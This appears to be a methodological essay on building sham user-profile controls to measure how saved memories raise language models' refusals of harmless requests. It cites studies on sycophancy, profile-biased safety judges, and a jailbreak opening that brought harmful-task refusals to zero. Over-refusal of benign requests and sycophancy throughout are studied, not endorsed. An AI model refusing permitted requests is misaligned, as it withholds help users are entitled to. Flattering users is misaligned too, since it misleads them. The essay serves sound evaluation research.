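Suppose the benign requests are questions about medicines that sound dangerous, and the tester wants to know whether saved facts about a user's work and family make a model refuse more of them. Both profiles below are invented.

| Real profile | Sham profile | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| I work nights as a pharmacy technician in Leeds. | I work nights as a hotel receptionist in Bristol. | Night work, a modestly paid job, a large English city |
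| My dad lives with me and takes sleeping pills. | My dad lives with me and collects old maps. | A parent at home, one fact about him |
| I'm nervous about a dosage exam in March. | I'm nervous about a singing exam in March. | The same feeling, cause and date |
| On my days off I bake sourdough bread. | On my days off I knit woollen socks. | A quiet hobby |

Each profile has 34 words, but models split words into tokens differently, so the tester should count tokens for every model in the test. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) is a good example of checking length. It replaced an assistant's earlier replies with neutral text, repeated to the length of the original, and confirmed that all 1,250 replacements matched exactly. However, it measured length by counting the chunks of text between spaces, which doesn't guarantee equal token counts. Repeating a phrase would also make a profile read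 strangely, so it is better to reword a sentence until the token counts agree.

Format and tone matter as much as length. The irrelevant-memory control in *VibeMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems for coding agents, was a fixed passage about someone's mother, the weather and a cat on a sofa, with the same wrapper and position as the real memories. Three models' solve rates were 0.7 to 3.4 points lower with it than with no memory, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. This is enough to show that the real memories did not help merely by adding text. But the passage was not matched in token count, and it reads like a language primer, not like notes on past work. In a refusal test it would count as filler, because it doesn't describe a person who could be making the request.

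The third row of the table matches self-disclosure. If the sham's writer confided nothing, the user-specific remainder would include the effect of confiding in the model as well as the effect of the pharmacy facts. Matching is harder when the fact under test is itself sensitive, such as a mental health condition. An equally personal confession in the sham, such as grief over a death, could itself make the model protective, while a neutral sentence would not match the tone. The tester can include both kinds of sham and report their results separately.

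The sham's job should also suggest the same gender and a similar class as the real profile's job, since models infer both from a job. For example, pharmacy technicians and hotel receptionists are both mostly women on modest pay. The other shams would have different jobs, cities and hobbies.

The sham drops three medical details at once, so the remainder measures their joint effect. The tester would have to restore them one at a time to find out which one matters.

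### Checking for subjects near the requests

A respectable job can be a bad choice for a sham profile. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models harmless requests that sound violent, sexual, illegal or otherwise harmful. Some prompts opened with "I'm a defense lawyer" or with a claim to be legal counsel for a national supreme court. These openings significantly raised refusals in Llama, Gemma and Apertus models, by twofold to twentyfold, but not in Qwen, which refused almost nothing. If a tester used a lawyer as the bland user for requests about crime, the sham profile itself would have a large effect on refusals.

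The study also tested a jailbreak opening, but not a neutral self-introduction. An opening such as "I am a pastry chef working for a national hotel chain" would have shown how much of the rise came from the claim of legal authority and how much from introducing oneself at all.

The effect also depended on language. On paragraphs from real Swiss court judgments, the supreme-court opening raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0% in English, but only from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. Shams should therefore be written in the language of the requests, and a sham that didn't change refusals in one language should be retested before it is used in another.

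*The Copy Ceiling* counted shared vocabulary and found that its irrelevant blocks still contained some of the names a good answer needed, because generic titles recurred across its 8,146 categories. It therefore compared more exposure to the answer with less, rather than with none. For a refusal test, the tester can easily count the words each sham shares with the requests, then have two people read the shams against the requests and flag any fact that might explain a request or make it look worse. The hotel receptionist profile passes for questions about medicines but would fail for questions about opening locked doors.

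### Repeated runs and a blind judge

Repeated runs account for the run-to-run variation that Larsen measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that researchers who collect only one answer per prompt mistake some of this variation for an effect of the prompt. It studies creative writing, but the argument applies to any output that varies between runs. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* ran each combination of model, memory and question ten times, and paired every answer with one produced without memory from the same search results in the same order.

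The test also needs requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. With a jailbreak prompt added, DeepSeek 3.2 refused 0.0% of the harmful tasks in all three of Yildirim's conditions. The remainder there is zero, but it would have been zero for almost any profile. A short pilot run without context can show which requests the model always or never refuses. The tester can then exclude these from the main test, but must fix the selection before running any profile. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* similarly selected its 300 candidate conversations before any length-matched results were seen.

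Like Hong and colleagues' evaluator, a safety judge can score the same answer differently when it sees a user profile, so it should not be shown one. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected financial and health advice from three models and had another model rate its safety on a seven-point scale. The judge rated the advice about 5 (safe) when it saw no profile, but about 3 (somewhat unsafe) when it saw the profile of a highly vulnerable user.

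Kempermann and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that a judge of user welfare must see the profile. Both positions are right, because a refusal is visible in the answer, while the answer's safety depends on the person receiving it. A test that measures both should use separate judges. Even a judge that sees the context may not use it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models as safety judges and found them unlikely to change their verdicts when the context conflicted with their existing notion of safety.

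Even if the profile is hidden from the judge, an answer may reveal it, for example by opening with "As a pharmacy technician, you probably know". Comparing the judge's labels with human labels in each condition would show whether such remarks affect the judge's error rate.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A tester uses five sham profiles and runs 200 benign requests ten times each, which gives 2,000 answers per condition.

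| Condition | Refusals of benign requests | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 20% | |
| Frame only | 22% | +2 points |
| Shams, average of five | 27% | +5 points |
| Real profile | 32% | +5 points |

The profile raised refusals by 12 points. The template and its instructions accounted for 2 of these, and a description of an irrelevant person added 5. The remaining 5 are specific to the user. Reruns alone could shift each rate by about a point, so the 2 points from the template and its instructions may be noise.

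Suppose the five shams had rates of 23%, 25%, 27%, 29% and 31%. The average is still 27%, but the remainder is 9 points when measured against the lowest sham and 1 point against the highest. A tester who wrote only one sham could have reported either figure.

The 12-point total still holds because it doesn't depend on the shams. Every sham produced more refusals than the frame alone, so adding an irrelevant person probably raises refusals, though by an amount that depends on the person. The real profile probably produces more refusals than a typical irrelevant one. With five shams, the 95% interval for the average sham's refusal rate is about 23% to 31%. That puts the remainder between 1 and 9 points, or a slightly wider range after allowing for noise in the real profile's own rate.

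The tester cannot yet conclude that the pharmacy facts are the reason. Irrelevant details alone moved the rate by 8 points, and the real profile is only 1 point above the top of that range. If the real profile were irrelevant too, it would still have the highest rate of the six one time in six. A tester using the usual 5% cutoff needs at least 19 shams, which lower that chance to one in 20. Adding shams takes little work, since the tester can reuse each one for every request.

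Dropping the 31% sham as a poor match after seeing its result would be a mistake. Looking for the cause of the result is useful, since it might be a detail that also appears in real profiles, but the published average should still include the sham.

The rates can go into one statistical model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends treating test items and sessions as random samples from a larger population, instead of as the only ones of interest. Adapted to refusals, that gives:

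log-odds of refusal = effect of the condition + effect of the request + effect of the particular profile

The last two terms are random. The model estimates how large the profile term usually is from the spread among the shams, so the average sham no longer looks more precise than it is. A single real profile has the same problem as a single sham, because its quirks can't be separated from the effect of the facts under test. A claim about pharmacy workers in general, and not just this one user, needs several real profiles too.

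Refusal rates for harmful and benign requests belong in separate tables because a combined rate can hide opposite changes. Suppose that adding the real profile to a prompt without context lowered the model's refusal rate from 90% to 82% on harmful requests and raised it from 20% to 32% on benign ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, the combined rate would rise from 55% to 57%, and the model would seem slightly more cautious even though it refused fewer harmful requests.

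### When the split depends on the order

The 2, 5 and 5 points come from adding the frame first, then a person, then the real facts. A different order can change the size of each part without changing the total. For example, the 2.42-point rise in inappropriate agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured when they combined a profile with a science conversation splits in two ways, depending on which is added first.

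| Order | Effect of the profile | Effect of the conversation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile added first | +6.97 | −4.55 | +2.42 |
| Conversation added first | +3.87 | −1.45 | +2.42 |

Neither row is wrong. If the two effects simply added up, the total would be 5.52 points. The missing 3.10 points are the interaction.

To check whether the frame and the facts interact, the tester needs one more condition, the real facts pasted in without the frame. Suppose the model refuses 26% of requests in this condition of the invented example. If the frame is added first, it accounts for 2 points and the facts for 10 (including the effect of describing any person). If the facts are added first, each accounts for 6. Together, the frame and the facts raise refusals by 4 points more than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because an instruction to use the profile gives the facts more weight.

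*Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects* reports a pain experiment with the same four-cell design. Each of 48 healthy volunteers received four painful saline injections in the jaw, two with a painkiller and two without, and the experimenter announced a painkiller for one injection in each pair. This allowed the researchers to measure the effect of the drug without the expectation and of the expectation without the drug. These two effects added up to 6,279 units of pain relief, but the drug and the expectation together gave only 5,455. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), so it is modest evidence for an interaction, but a standard trial with only drug and placebo groups could not have detected it.

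Bank forecasters face the same problem when they explain why this year's loss forecast differs from last year's. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out that changing the inputs one at a time always accounts for the whole difference, but each input's share depends on the order of the changes. One remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each input's contribution over every possible order. In the refusal example, it assigns 4 points to the frame and 8 to the facts.

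The average is useful when a report has room for only one split, but it hides the interaction, so the four original rates should appear next to it. Averaging also makes sense only over possible orders. The frame can be added before or after the facts, but no prompt can contain the real facts about a user without describing a person, so the step from frame to sham has to come before the step from sham to real profile.

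### Two designs to borrow from

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) built a sequence of controls that a refusal test could copy. They tested whether a model that plays a historical figure also represents that person's false beliefs as true. Before each test statement, they put 32 questions and answers containing biographical facts about a figure such as Charles Darwin, without giving the name. They then read the model's activations with a probe trained to tell true statements from false ones.

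Their measure compares two kinds of false statement, those the person would have believed (for Darwin, that light travels through an invisible "aether") and those the person would have rejected. A positive gap means the biographical facts favored the statements the person would have believed. They averaged the gap over 15 personas and ran three controls with the same chat format. One used 32 facts chosen at random from the other 14 personas. The other two used neutral facts of matched length, either copied from Wikipedia or written by a GPT model in Wikipedia's style.

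| Text before the statements | Gap, Llama 3.3 70B | Gap, Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The persona's own facts | +0.88 | +1.18 |
| Facts shuffled from other personas | +0.67 | −0.27 |
| Neutral facts copied from Wikipedia | +0.36 | −0.16 |
| Neutral facts written by a GPT model | +0.33 | −2.24 |

The main text says that the controls do not reproduce the effect. That is true of Qwen, but on Llama the neutral facts produced more than a third of the gap and the shuffled biographies about three quarters. Only 0.21 of Llama's 0.88 gap depended on having the right person's facts. The appendix notes this and describes the effect of the specific person as a small additional boost.

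The Qwen column is a strong reason to use more than one control text. The two sets of neutral facts had the same purpose, format and approximate length, but their results differ by 2.08, more than the whole effect of the persona's own facts. A paper would have reported a remainder of 3.42 if it had used only the GPT-written set, and 1.34 if it had used only the Wikipedia set.

In a refusal test, the equivalent of the neutral facts would be filler written as a profile, and the equivalent of the shuffled biographies would be facts drawn from many other users. Shuffled facts don't replace a sham profile, because they don't describe a coherent person and may contradict one another. The study also measured a probe's reading of a persona assigned to the model, so its results don't show how user profiles affect refusals.

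A small first experiment, posted on a forum in August 2026, shows how to lengthen a real profile while trying not to change what it implies. It tested whether an instruction to use memories only when directly relevant works differently with a larger profile. The experiment ran GPT-5.2 on 300 questions with saved profiles from PersistBench, a published benchmark. Of these, 200 invited sycophancy and 100 required the model to use information about the user.

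The author doubled each profile by writing one new memory for every existing one. No new memory could repeat or contradict another, or introduce a fact that could itself cause the behavior under study. The new memories came first, so the original ones stayed in order and closest to the question. These are good rules for extending a profile with sham material, but the author acknowledges that the added memories still had content. Inserting them also changed where the original memories sat within the profile.

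| Share of answers that failed | Original profile | Doubled profile |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, no instruction | 58% | 50% |
| Sycophancy, with instruction | 41.5% | 31.5% |
| Ignored relevant facts, no instruction | 18% | 21% |
| Ignored relevant facts, with instruction | 19% | 24% |

The instruction reduced sycophancy by 16.5 points with the original profiles and 18.5 with the doubled ones. The 2-point difference has a 97.5% range from −7.5 to +12, and the author considers the experiment inconclusive. The drop of 8 to 10 points from doubling alone may be the more interesting result, but it has no published range. It could come from the extra length or from what the added memories mentioned. Writing two or three different sets of additions would help separate these explanations.

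A judge needs to see a saved belief to score sycophancy toward it, so the author showed the judge the doubled profile every time, even when GPT-5.2 had seen only the original. This kept the judge's view of the user the same across conditions, but it also meant that the judge assessed some answers against memories the model never received. The effect on the scores seems small, because when the judge rescored the same answers with the doubled profile, failures went from 57% to 58% on the sycophancy questions and from 15% to 18% on the others. For refusals it is simpler to hide the profile from the judge, but showing a fixed profile is a sensible fallback for measures that depend on the profile.

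### The objection that users meet the whole effect

One objection to the placebo control is that it addresses a question no user has, since nobody uses an assistant with a sham profile. In the invented example, the assistant refuses the pharmacy technician's harmless questions 32% of the time instead of 20%, and it makes no difference to her which part of the prompt is responsible.

For measuring exposure, the objection is correct. A company deciding whether to launch a memory feature, or a regulator estimating how many people it affects, needs the total effect, and a sham comparison can't replace that. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek advice from a language model daily for five days. They compared a model with no personalization with models that drew on past conversations or on a survey. People who used the personalized models differed in how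 they sought advice and shared information. Because the study was about the effect of personalization as a whole, a non-personalized model was the right comparison.

A developer who wants to reduce the 12 points needs the split because each part has a different remedy. If the frame is responsible, the developer can rewrite the instructions. If having any profile raises refusals, the system could insert profiles less often. If the pharmacy facts are the cause, the problem is how the model interprets them, and the model may need further training. A developer who saw only the total might delete the sensitive facts and find that most of the extra refusals remained. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* argues similarly that designers of AI agents have little evidence about which choices matter unless they isolate the components.

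*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* reports such a case, though it measured accuracy rather than refusals. A model shown several proposed solutions answered less accurately than when it solved the problem afresh. In a preregistered split of this loss, solutions to unrelated problems lowered accuracy by 16.4 points, and replacing them with solutions to the right problem recovered 4.5 points, a gain not distinguishable from zero. Collecting better solutions would probably have addressed the wrong part of the loss.

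The total can also miss an effect. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, a memory that the user was a Democrat shifted the political balance of an agent's sources slightly to the left. The shift was 0.035 on a scale from −1 to 1 when compared with no memory, and its confidence interval included zero. It was 0.05 when compared with the houseplant memory, and the interval excluded zero. The two estimates are very close, but a reader who looked only at significance would draw opposite conclusions.

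Even a well-measured split only predicts what a fix will do. In the invented example, adding the frame first raised refusals by 2 points, but removing it from the finished product would cut them by 6 points, from 32% to 26%, because the facts have less effect without it. The developer should therefore measure the total again after changing any component.
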